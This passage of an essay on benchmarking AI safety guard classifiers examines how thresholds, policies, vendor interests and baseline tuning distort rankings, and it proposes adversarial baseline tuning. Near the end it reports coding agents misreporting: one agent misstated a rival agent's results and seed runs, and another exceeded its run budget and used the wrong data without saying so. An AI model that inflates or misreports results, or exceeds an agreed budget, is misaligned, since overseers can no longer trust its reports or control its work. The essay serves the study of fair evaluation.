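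Differences in policy about what counts as harmful explain much of the reversal for GuardReasoner. In Harsh and colleagues' test, it caught 88% of the violent texts and 92% of those about suicide or self-harm. It caught only 29% of the harassment and 19% of the profanity, while WildGuard caught 70% and 56%. A user who doesn't want to block swearing could reasonably prefer GuardReasoner, and the lead its developers reported on requests for harmful help may be real.

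The 48-point reversal for ShieldGemma is weak evidence about the model's general quality, too. The 9B version caught about 1% of the harmful examples on finance and law, compared with 52% on cybersecurity, and its published policy has no category for financial or legal misconduct. ShieldGemma is also easy to run incorrectly, as the wide spread of scores in earlier papers suggests.

Newer versions of a guard did not always do better. In *Poly-Guard*, the first Llama Guard averages 26.4 and the second 57.8, but the third (8B) drops to 44.1 and the fourth reaches only 45.9. The 1B version of Llama Guard 3 averages 48.3, higher than the 8B version, but its precision and recall are both close to 50% in every column. If half of the examples are harmful, as their construction in pairs suggests, tossing a coin would produce similar results, and flagging everything would score about 67, higher than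 13 of the 19 guards.

The outside tests also disagree. IBM's Granite Guardian (3B) beats WildGuard by 4.4 points in *Poly-Guard*, while the 8B version trails WildGuard by 0.8 points in Harsh and colleagues' test. Independent testing can remove the developers' stake in the result, but the testers still choose the texts, labels and settings.

### The outsiders' own choices

Independent testers do not necessarily configure tools more carefully. *Meta-analysis of (single-cell method) benchmarks reveals the need for extensibility and interoperability* surveyed 62 benchmarks of software for studying individual cells. In more than 60% of them, the authors had not helped develop any of the methods they tested, but 66% of the 62 benchmarks covered only default settings. Using defaults applies the same rule to every tool, but the defaults can suit some tools much better than others.

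Harsh and colleagues rank guards by recall because they consider missing harmful content worse than flagging safe content. That priority is sensible for some buyers, but a guard that flagged everything would rank first with 100% recall. Qwen3Guard leads the ranking at 84.0%, but it also flagged about 46% of the safe texts and ranks fifth by accuracy. PoliteGuard, a small model from Intel, flagged 59% of the unsafe texts and, judging by its precision, about 54% of the safe ones. It barely distinguishes the two, yet it ranks above GuardReasoner, ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 4.

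Qwen3Guard's first place in recall also depends on counting its third label, "controversial", as unsafe, as Harsh and colleagues do. They point out that if they had counted it as safe, the model's recall would have dropped to 46.8% and its rank from first to tenth. Its precision would have risen from 68.8% to 89.1%, the highest of all 14 models.

About 85% of the texts in Harsh and colleagues' test, including all the safe ones, come from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection with automatic toxicity scores from Google's Perspective API. Harsh and colleagues labelled a text unsafe if its highest relevant score was above 0.5, so the test largely measures how well each guard agrees with another classifier.

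They checked other cut-offs and found that the ranking by recall stayed stable but the ranking by F1 changed. The table shows their results for the five guards with the highest recall, plus a calculated row for a guard that flags everything.

| Guard | F1, cut-off 0.3 | F1, cut-off 0.5 | F1, cut-off 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (4B) | 81.9 | 75.6 | 49.4 |
| Nemotron Safety (8B) | 75.6 | 76.1 | 52.5 |
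| WildGuard (7B) | 73.9 | 73.4 | 53.1 |
| MD-Judge (7B) | 71.5 | 72.0 | 54.3 |
| Granite Guardian (8B) | 69.2 | 72.6 | 55.3 |
| Flagging everything | 95.1 | 70.7 | 39.4 |

The ranking of the five guards reverses completely between the lowest cut-off (0.3) and the highest (0.7), even though their answers are the same in all three columns. At 0.3, 90.6% of the texts count as unsafe, compared with only 24.5% at 0.7, so the lower cut-off favors guards that flag many texts.

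The middle column is uncertain. Each guard's error counts, shown in a figure in the paper, imply an F1 of 73.8 for Nemotron instead of 76.1, which would put Qwen3Guard first. The reversal between 0.3 and 0.7 remains with either set of numbers.

RealToxicityPrompts is so large that the overall ranking also hides a weakness in Qwen3Guard. Harsh and colleagues kept 154 forbidden requests from the StrongREJECT data set. Qwen3Guard caught 84 of them, while the other four guards in the table caught all 154. Giving each of the four source data sets equal weight when averaging recall would move Qwen3Guard from first to last among these five guards. Someone who wants to stop direct requests for harmful help would learn more from the results on those 154 requests than from the overall ranking.

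Harsh and colleagues conclude that larger models are not safer and describe an "inverse correlation" between size and performance, but the correlation they report between size and recall is slightly positive (0.21) and not significant. The 14 models come from different developers, each with its own policy, so the test can't isolate the effect of size. The largest model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS Safeguard, caught only 24.9% of the unsafe texts, but it applies whatever policy the tester supplies, so its score also depends on that policy text.

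*Poly-Guard* reports recall, false alarms and F1, which gives a more balanced picture. It leaves out AUPRC because several commercial services return no scores. Without AUPRC, readers cannot tell whether a poor result comes from a badly placed threshold or a failure to recognise the harm.

### Tests by companies with a stake

*No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) compares commercial guardrails from Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI, Guardrails AI and Enkrypt AI. Kumar and colleagues work for Enkrypt AI, as the title page and abstract make clear. They mainly argue that stronger protection usually reduces usability, which is a less self-serving claim than simply saying their employer's guardrail won.

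The company also built some of the test data. One new set contains long prompts aimed at guards that read only a limited amount of text, such as 4,096 tokens. Attackers could exploit that limit, but a vendor knows whether its own product has it before designing the test. Another part comes from a data set by Guardrails AI, one of the competitors. Enkrypt AI's team removed the overtly harmful prompts, checked the rest by hand, and used them to test whether guards wrongly flag harmless prompts. Any harmful prompt the team missed would count against a guard that caught it.

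The team tested general chat models as guards using a simple prompt, a detailed one and one that asks for step-by-step reasoning. Papers often put less effort into configuring competitors. The appendix contains the full prompts and details of the data.

Its main measure, weighted F1, also differs from the F1 in most guard papers, so its scores should not be compared with theirs. Weighted F1 averages the F1 for harmful texts and the F1 for harmless ones, weighted by the number of each. If 10% of the texts are harmful, a guard that flags nothing gets an F1 of 0 on the harmful texts and 94.7 on the harmless ones, so its weighted F1 is 85.3.

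Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, published *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* in partnership with Nvidia, whose guard models are among those tested. The firm says it conducted the analysis independently. It ran every model on the same 7,232 prompts and averaged F1 over three data sets with equal weight. It also printed the prompts it used and sorted the models by how much of the input the firm had written itself.

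| What each model received | Models |
|---|---|
| Its own chat template or service, with nothing added | Qwen3Guard, Llama Guard 3 and 4, newer Nvidia guards, OpenAI's moderation service |
| A prompt from its developers' documentation | WildGuard, older Nvidia guards |
| A policy by Artificial Analysis | GPT-OSS Safeguard, Granite Guardian, ShieldGemma |
| A general classifier prompt by Artificial Analysis | Two GPT-OSS chat models |

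All of Nvidia's guards ran with Nvidia's own instructions, while three rival families depended on policies that Artificial Analysis wrote. This difference follows from how the models work and is no sign of favouritism, but it made those three families' results more vulnerable to poor wording.

The policies also differ from one another. The policy for Granite Guardian forbids jailbreak attempts, which the other two don't mention. The one for ShieldGemma leaves out sexual content, which the other two cover at least in part. Google's own tests gave ShieldGemma one type of harm at a time, but here it received a single broad rule. Artificial Analysis acknowledges that this rule is broader than the four categories ShieldGemma advertises and makes the task "broader, not easier".

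Two tests can use different sets of prompts from the same data set. Artificial Analysis used 5,083 prompts from ToxicChat, about 7% of them toxic, and Rao and colleagues used 2,853, of which 12.7% were harmful. A guard that flagged every prompt would have an F1 of about 13 on the larger set and 22.5 on the smaller one, so a guard's F1 may differ between the two tests even if it works equally well in both.

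The methodology section gives no rule for handling Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label, a choice that changed recall by 37 points in Harsh and colleagues' test. But the published prompts let readers find other problems. Granite Guardian's prompt asks whether the user's message breaks the rule, then tells the model to answer "yes" if "the last assistant's text" does, although this test contains no assistant text. It is unknown whether this confused the model, but anyone with the public weights can correct the sentence and rerun the test.

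## Rules for fairer comparisons and adversarial baseline tuning

People who test someone else's guard usually have little reason to find out why it does badly. In adversarial baseline tuning, a person or team that gains if the baseline wins configures it under the same rules and budget as the new tool. None of the guard papers described above reports doing this, but researchers in other fields have tried most parts of the method.

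### The procedure

1. Fix the question. Both sides agree in writing on what the comparison should decide and which measure will decide it.
2. Split the data into a validation set for tuning and a test set whose labels neither side sees. Near-duplicates go into the same set.
3. Set the budget. Both sides get the same number of configurations, computing and working time, and the rules state what they may change.
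4. Appoint an advocate for the baseline. This can be its developers, a team that competes with the new tool, a paid tester or an AI agent.
5. Tune both tools on the validation data only.
6. Freeze the settings. Each side hands over a finished program that turns a text into a score and a verdict.
7. Test once. A third party runs both programs on the test set.
8. Publish every configuration that either side tried, with its validation score.

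The advocate needs to help choose the question and the data as well as the settings. In the two pairs of methods that Nießl and colleagues examined, the data affected the results more than anything else, so an advocate who joins after the authors have picked the test set may be too late.

Each kind of advocate has a weakness. A baseline's developers know it best and care about its reputation, but they may have moved on to a newer model. A competing team wants the new tool to lose, but may know little about the baseline. A paid tester on a flat fee has an incentive to stop early, so the fee should rise with the baseline's test score. An AI agent pursues whatever target its instructions set. If the new tool's authors write those instructions and decide when the agent stops, they are still configuring the baseline.

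Either side may overfit by picking settings that only suit the validation examples, but its own frozen settings then do worse on the test set. A larger validation set reduces this risk for both.

### A new guard against ShieldGemma-2B

Suppose a team wants to show that its new guard beats ShieldGemma-2B, which scored 81.2 on OpenAI Moderation in one paper and 13.9 in another. All scores in this example are invented.

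The two sides want to know which guard better detects prompts that break a written policy with six rules. They choose F1 as the deciding measure and also report AUPRC. They split 4,000 new prompts, 20% of them harmful, into a validation set of 1,000 and a test set of 3,000. Each side may try 50 configurations over two working days. A configuration is a prompt template, a wording of the rules and a way of combining scores. Thresholds don't count towards the 50, because every threshold can be tried on a guard's saved scores without running the guard again. Neither side may train its model further.

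The team invites Google to configure ShieldGemma and waits three weeks. Google doesn't reply, so the team hires a tester and says so in the paper. A deadline like this stops a silent rival from blocking publication. The tester's log includes these four set-ups:

| Set-up for ShieldGemma-2B | Validation F1 |
|---|---|
| All six rules in one prompt, verdict read from the printed answer | 15 |
| One rule at a time, highest probability of "Yes", threshold 0.5 | 48 |
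| The same, with the threshold chosen on the validation data | 68 |
| The same, with examples of violations added to each rule | 73 |

The tester freezes the last set-up and also submits the second set-up as the default. On the test set, ShieldGemma scores 71 with tuning and 47 without, while the new guard scores 77 with tuning and 75 without. The new guard therefore leads by 6 points after tuning, with a paired bootstrap interval from 3 to 9. If the team had stopped at the first set-up, it would have reported a lead of about 62 points.

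The new guard wins either way, but its lead would be 28 points for a customer who never adjusts anything and six for one willing to spend two days on tuning. If the tester had tried 50 configurations and none had scored above 15, that would also have been useful, because a low score is much more convincing when the tester was paid to raise it.

The procedure needs little computing. Fifty configurations, 1,000 prompts and six rules make 300,000 short passes through the model. At 25 milliseconds each, about what Wen, Mo and colleagues measured for models twice this size, they would take just over two hours on one graphics processor. The human work takes longer. Two days of a tester's time is a significant commitment for a small team, and labelling takes 100 hours if three people each spend 30 seconds on each of the 4,000 prompts. A team could avoid the labelling by splitting an existing test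 set, but one of the guards may already have been trained on it. It could also limit the procedure to the one or two rivals on which its main claim depends.

A hosted service would be harder to handle, because the company might change the model between tuning and testing. Running both stages within a few days reduces that risk. Saving every response with its date lets others recalculate the scores even if they can't repeat the run.

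### Neutral testers and opposing sides

The better-known remedy is to have people with no stake in the result run the comparison. In 2013, the statisticians Anne-Laure Boulesteix, Sabine Lauer and Manuel Eugster called for more neutral comparison studies. They set three conditions: the comparison is the paper's main purpose rather than support for a new method, the authors are reasonably neutral, and they choose the methods, data and measures rationally.

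Neutral evaluators have no rival to make look bad, but neutrality doesn't give them a motive to tune any tool well. That probably helps explain why two thirds of the single-cell benchmarks described earlier covered only default settings. Adversarial tuning gives the work to people with opposing interests, who have a motive to do it well, and needs neutral people only to hold the test labels and run the final programs.

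Psychologists have used a similar arrangement, called adversarial collaboration, to settle disputes. Gary Latham and Miriam Erez had published experiments with opposite conclusions about whether people perform better when they help set their own goals. In the 1980s they designed new experiments together, with Edwin Locke as mediator. Much of the disagreement came from the instructions. Latham's experimenters had explained the reasons for an assigned goal, while Erez's had just told people what to do. Neither had thought of this as a difference in method, much as researchers writing a guard paper may not think of a prompt template as one.

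In another case, Daniel Kahneman had reported that everyday happiness stops rising above a certain income, while Matthew Killingsworth had reported that it keeps rising. In 2023 they re-analysed Killingsworth's data together, with Barbara Mellers as facilitator. They found that happiness kept rising with income for most people but levelled off at around $100,000 a year among the unhappiest fifth. Kahneman's original questions had detected unhappiness well but were poor at distinguishing degrees of happiness.

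These examples show that opponents working together can find a cause that neither found alone. They are weaker evidence that the arrangement would work for routine comparisons, since these researchers cared deeply about one question, whereas a guard's developers may see it used as a baseline in dozens of papers a year.

### Competitions between training algorithms

A competition can spread the work of tuning by having every team configure its own entry. Dahl, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms*, proposed one for the algorithms that train neural networks. They argued that researchers who propose a method and also control its baselines have a conflict of interest. Comparisons by outsiders had not settled which methods were better, because a method's supporters can always find fault with the settings unless they choose them themselves, as they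 do in a competition.

AlgoPerf measures how long each algorithm takes to train several models to a fixed level of performance on the same hardware. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) describes the rules of its first round. Entrants could change the training algorithm but not the model. On one track, they supplied a single range of settings for all tasks. For each task, the organisers drew five configurations from that range and recorded the fastest time to reach the target. They repeated this five times with new random seeds and used the median. On the other track, entrants got no outside tuning, and any time their algorithm spent tuning itself counted as training time.

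Ten teams sent in 18 entries. The winner on the first track trained models about 28% faster on average than a baseline the organisers had tuned for the competition. On the second track, only one entry beat the baseline, by about 8%. The repeated runs mattered on ResNet, an image classification task, where several entries reached the target at least once but only one did so reliably.

Scoring the entries took about 49,240 hours on machines with eight graphics processors each, which no small team could afford. Kasimbeg and colleagues suggest using three repetitions instead of five. Identical hardware also does not guarantee equal treatment. Entrants could use either of two software frameworks, and before the organisers improved the code, the same task could run up to 60% slower in one than in the other. After the improvements, most differences were within 12%.

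*Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer round with 13 entries and nine tasks, in which each entry had to use one configuration throughout. AdEMAMix, an optimizer that adds a slow-moving average to AdamW, came second. But its settings phased in that average over 500,000 steps, and none of the tasks ran for much more than 100,000, so the entry was in effect a well-tuned AdamW. A version that really used the average came twelfth.

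Muon's score also depended heavily on its settings. One version scored 0.314 with another entry's settings and 0.423 with its own, on a scale where 1 means fastest on every task. Distributing the computation better across processors, a substantial engineering improvement, had added only 0.017.

This round was not neutral by Boulesteix's standard, because two members of the reporting team, Ahmed Khaled and Alice Yang, also helped to develop Schedule-Free AdamW, the method behind the winning entry. Competition organisers often have methods of their own, so a competition needs fixed rules and public code, which leave much less room for favouritism than an ordinary results table does.

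### Default settings and tuned settings

An objection to this tuning is that most users keep the recommended settings, so a comparison should too. Pham and colleagues, for example, ran each competing guard with the text-generation settings its developers recommend.

Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues measured how much this choice matters for training algorithms by trying 100 configurations of each of four algorithms on all nine tasks. The scores below compare each task's time limit with the time an algorithm needed, so a higher score means a faster algorithm.

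| Algorithm | Best single configuration for all tasks | Best configuration for each task | Share of performance kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAdamW | 0.989 | 1.509 | 65.5% |
| Muon | 0.927 | 1.973 | 47.0% |
| DiLoCo | 0.786 | 1.279 | 61.4% |
| AdEMAMix | 0.583 | 1.403 | 41.5% |

NAdamW, a variant of AdamW, is the best choice for someone who wants one configuration for every task, while Muon is clearly the best for someone who will tune it for each task. The exact figures depend on the ranges searched, and the team projected some of the finishing times, but the gap between 1.973 and 1.509 is large. Neither ranking is fair for everybody, so a paper should print a default row and a tuned row for each tool and say which one its main claim uses. It should also treat both sides the same way, because comparing a tuned new tool with a rival's defaults doesn't help either kind of user choose between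 them.

### Public records as baselines

Keller Jordan, who started the NanoGPT speedrun, has argued that open contests solve the problem of under-tuned baselines. In the speedrun, people compete to train a small language model to a fixed error level as fast as possible. The baseline is always the current record, which many people have already tried to improve. If a record uses a new method that doesn't help, somebody can set the next record by removing that method.

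Muon, which Jordan helped to develop, is the main example. Each step takes longer with Muon than with AdamW, so anyone who could tune AdamW to match its progress per step would have set a record by switching back. Seven researchers later set 12 more records, all using Muon. The blogger varunneal quotes Jordan as writing "I only trust speedruns" and describes how the record fell from 45 minutes to about 2.2.

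This is strong evidence about small models, but Wen and colleagues found that Muon's advantage shrank on larger ones. The argument also depends on many teams competing, because a record that only two teams have tried to beat is not much better than an ordinary baseline.

Newer papers report modest gains against such records. On a speedrun track that counts training steps, *A Physical Response-and-Memory Model for Muon Optimization* (2026) reports reaching the target in 2,635 steps, 2% fewer than the record at the time, 2,690. The paper describes the record as "tuned adversarially" by the community and therefore harder to beat than a baseline its authors chose. *Hybrid Momentum Methods for Optimizing Deep Learning Models* (2026) compares its optimizer with a publicly tuned version of Muon and reports a slightly lower error after 3,200 steps than Muon reached after 3,250. These gains are far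 smaller than the speed-ups that earlier papers claimed over AdamW. The figures are not directly comparable because the baselines differ, but small gains are to be expected when many people have already improved the competitor.

Guard developers could run a similar contest. The organisers would need fresh, hidden prompts for each round, because entrants could gradually fit their guards to the labels of a permanent public test set.

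### AI agents as tuners

Coding agents, which have improved quickly, could be assigned to tune each baseline to perform as well as it can. In an earlier test, *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, agents struggled to reproduce known speedrun improvements even with the previous record's code and optional hints. In May 2026, agents set new speedrun records.

In *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), Prime Intellect let Codex and Claude Code, coding agents from OpenAI and Anthropic, work on the step-counting track for two weeks. They made about 10,000 runs and used about 14,000 hours on Nvidia H200 processors, which would cost $42,000 at an illustrative $3 an hour. Claude reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry.

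The agents were good at searching settings and combining published ideas, but they made some of the same mistakes as human authors. They sometimes tried a new optimizer without first retuning basic settings such as the learning rate, and so dropped methods that might have worked. Codex sometimes stopped runs before the training schedule had finished. Claude also overrated its own results and underrated Codex's. It wrongly stated that Codex had not repeated any runs with different random seeds, and in a few cases it reported worse step counts for Codex than the true ones. An agent that tunes one side of a comparison should therefore not write the report on both sides.

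Ordinary baselines need far less computing. Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, asked Claude Opus 5 to build baselines for 36 prediction tasks from papers in leading scientific journals. Each paper had introduced a deep learning method. The agent wrote one script per attempt, which could run for up to 30 minutes without a graphics processor or any pretrained model. The team measured

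baseline strength = (baseline's score − trivial score) / (published method's score − trivial score)

where the trivial score comes from a rule such as always predicting the most common answer. If that rule scores 50, the published method 90 and the agent's baseline 88, the strength is 38/40, or 95%.

The median strength was 95.5%, and on 12 of the 36 tasks the agent's typical baseline matched or beat the published method. On six tasks the strength was below 50%, so some of the deep learning methods had a large advantage over the agent's baselines. The 180 attempts took at most 90 hours of script time in total.

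For most tasks, the agent could read the published score, which may have helped it decide when to keep trying. It could not see the test labels, and another experiment suggests that the extra information mattered little. On nine tasks, the team removed the task descriptions and then the paper's text as well. Removing the paper's text lowered the median strength only from 88% to 82–83%, though nine tasks are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

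Other studies also found room for improvement in published work. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) reports that at least one of four agents improved on the published baseline in each of 20 scientific benchmarks, by 1.1% to 64.4%. Each gain is the best result from several agents, so the smallest may be luck. In *RSI-Forge* (2026), at least one agent session beat the reproduced baseline in 68 of 120 research environments. The successes were concentrated where the baseline was weak, with a median normalised score of 0.46 compared with 0.76 elsewhere.

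Just 5% of the successful sessions in *RSI-Forge* involved only parameter tuning. The rest also involved repairing code, comparing alternatives or changing the method. This is a problem if an agent acts as the advocate for a baseline, because an agent told to make ShieldGemma win might replace much of it. The rules could, for instance, allow new prompts, thresholds and generation settings but forbid new training or a second model.

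Someone other than the agent doing the tuning also needs to enforce the budget. In *Applying an Agentic Coding Tool for Improving Published Algorithm Implementations*, Suwannik (2026) told Claude Code to reproduce and then improve 11 published algorithms in up to 20 runs each. The agent reported success on all 11, each within a working day, but on one it continued to 38 runs after failing to beat the baseline in 20. It also chose which measure and data set to improve, and sometimes used the wrong data without reporting it. Suwannik did not audit the code, so the 11 successes are weaker evidence about the algorithms than about the process, which one person can now run in a day but someone still has to check.

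For a guard, these problems are fairly easy to solve. The third party can keep the test labels and scoring program outside the agent's reach, as Ellington and colleagues did, and cut off access after 50 configurations. A separate copy of the same agent, with the same instructions apart from the tool's name, can tune the new guard. This would cost little and leave a complete log, though it would not remove every difference, since an agent may know more about a well-known older model than about one released last week.

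### Lighter rules

Many papers will not go through the whole procedure. Simpler rules would have helped in several of the cases described earlier.

| Rule | Where it would have helped | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Send the settings to the rival's developers before publication | ShieldGemma-2B's score of 13.9, which its developers would have recognised as a fault | They may not reply |
| Mark copied numbers | WildGuard's 72.1 on OpenAI Moderation, where readers could have told how many teams measured it | The original score may be wrong |
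| Release prompts and raw outputs | NemoGuard's missing verdicts on WildGuardTest | Somebody has to examine them |
| Give one operating point per row | Qwen3Guard's average of 90.0, which falls to about 86 in either mode | The chosen point may still suit one tool better |
| Give both sides equal budgets | GPT-4o's eight-point gain from a second prompt | Earlier development work is hard to count |

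Asking a competing tool's developers to check the settings used for it probably improves a comparison the most for the effort involved. The request fits in one email with the prompt, the threshold and a few example outputs, and the developers know what their tool's normal results look like. Two or three weeks is enough time for them to reply. If they suggest different settings, the paper can report both scores.

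Marking copied numbers takes little effort, but authors don't always do it. Podstawski found a table whose 32 baseline scores all matched an earlier paper's, with no statement that they came from there.

Raw outputs let others recalculate scores, apply another threshold or run a paired test. A guard outputs a label and a probability for each text, so a file covering all the usual test sets would be small. Outputs from attack tests can contain the harmful instructions that the attack was meant to obtain, so authors could share those on request.

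Equal budgets are easiest to enforce when both sides start from the same code. *AI4AI-Bench* (2026) tests how well agents improve existing training programs. Its baseline is the original program, run with the same hardware, 12-hour limit and scoring as the agent's version. Only the source code differs, so a win must come from the agent's changes or from chance. Guards from different companies have no common starting point, so equal information is a more realistic aim. For example, Jiang and colleagues gave policy-aware rivals the same candidate policies as their own guard.

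The machine learning conference NeurIPS has a checklist that requires authors to state whether they report data splits, settings and how they chose them. Its guidance also tells them to provide scripts that reproduce the results of both the new method and the baselines. Authors can answer "no" and explain why. The checklist has no separate question about who configured the baselines or whether they got as much tuning as the new method.

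REFORMS, a 2024 reporting standard for science that uses machine learning, is more direct. One of its 32 items requires authors to justify that their baselines are appropriate, and another covers tuning details. This makes authors think about the choice, but they still judge for themselves whether a baseline is appropriate. A reviewer would find it easier to check a few facts than to check that judgment.

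### A table for each baseline

A paper could list those facts for every competitor in a short table, in an appendix if space is tight. The entries here come from the invented ShieldGemma comparison.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and version | ShieldGemma-2B, public weights, with download date |
| Source of the score | Re-run, not copied |
| Who configured it | Paid tester, with a fee that rises with ShieldGemma's test score |
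| Contact with developers | Google invited; no reply within three weeks |
| Input | Google's template, one rule at a time, with examples added to each rule |
| Verdict | Highest probability of "Yes" over six rules; threshold chosen on validation data |
| Tuning budget | 50 configurations and two days; the same for the new guard |
| Tuning data | 1,000 validation prompts; test labels hidden |
| Test F1, default settings | 47 (new guard: 75) |
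| Test F1, tuned | 71 (new guard: 77; interval for the lead: 3 to 9 points) |
| Developers' own score | None on this test set; 81.2 on OpenAI Moderation at the best threshold |
| Files | All prompts, configurations, scores and verdicts |
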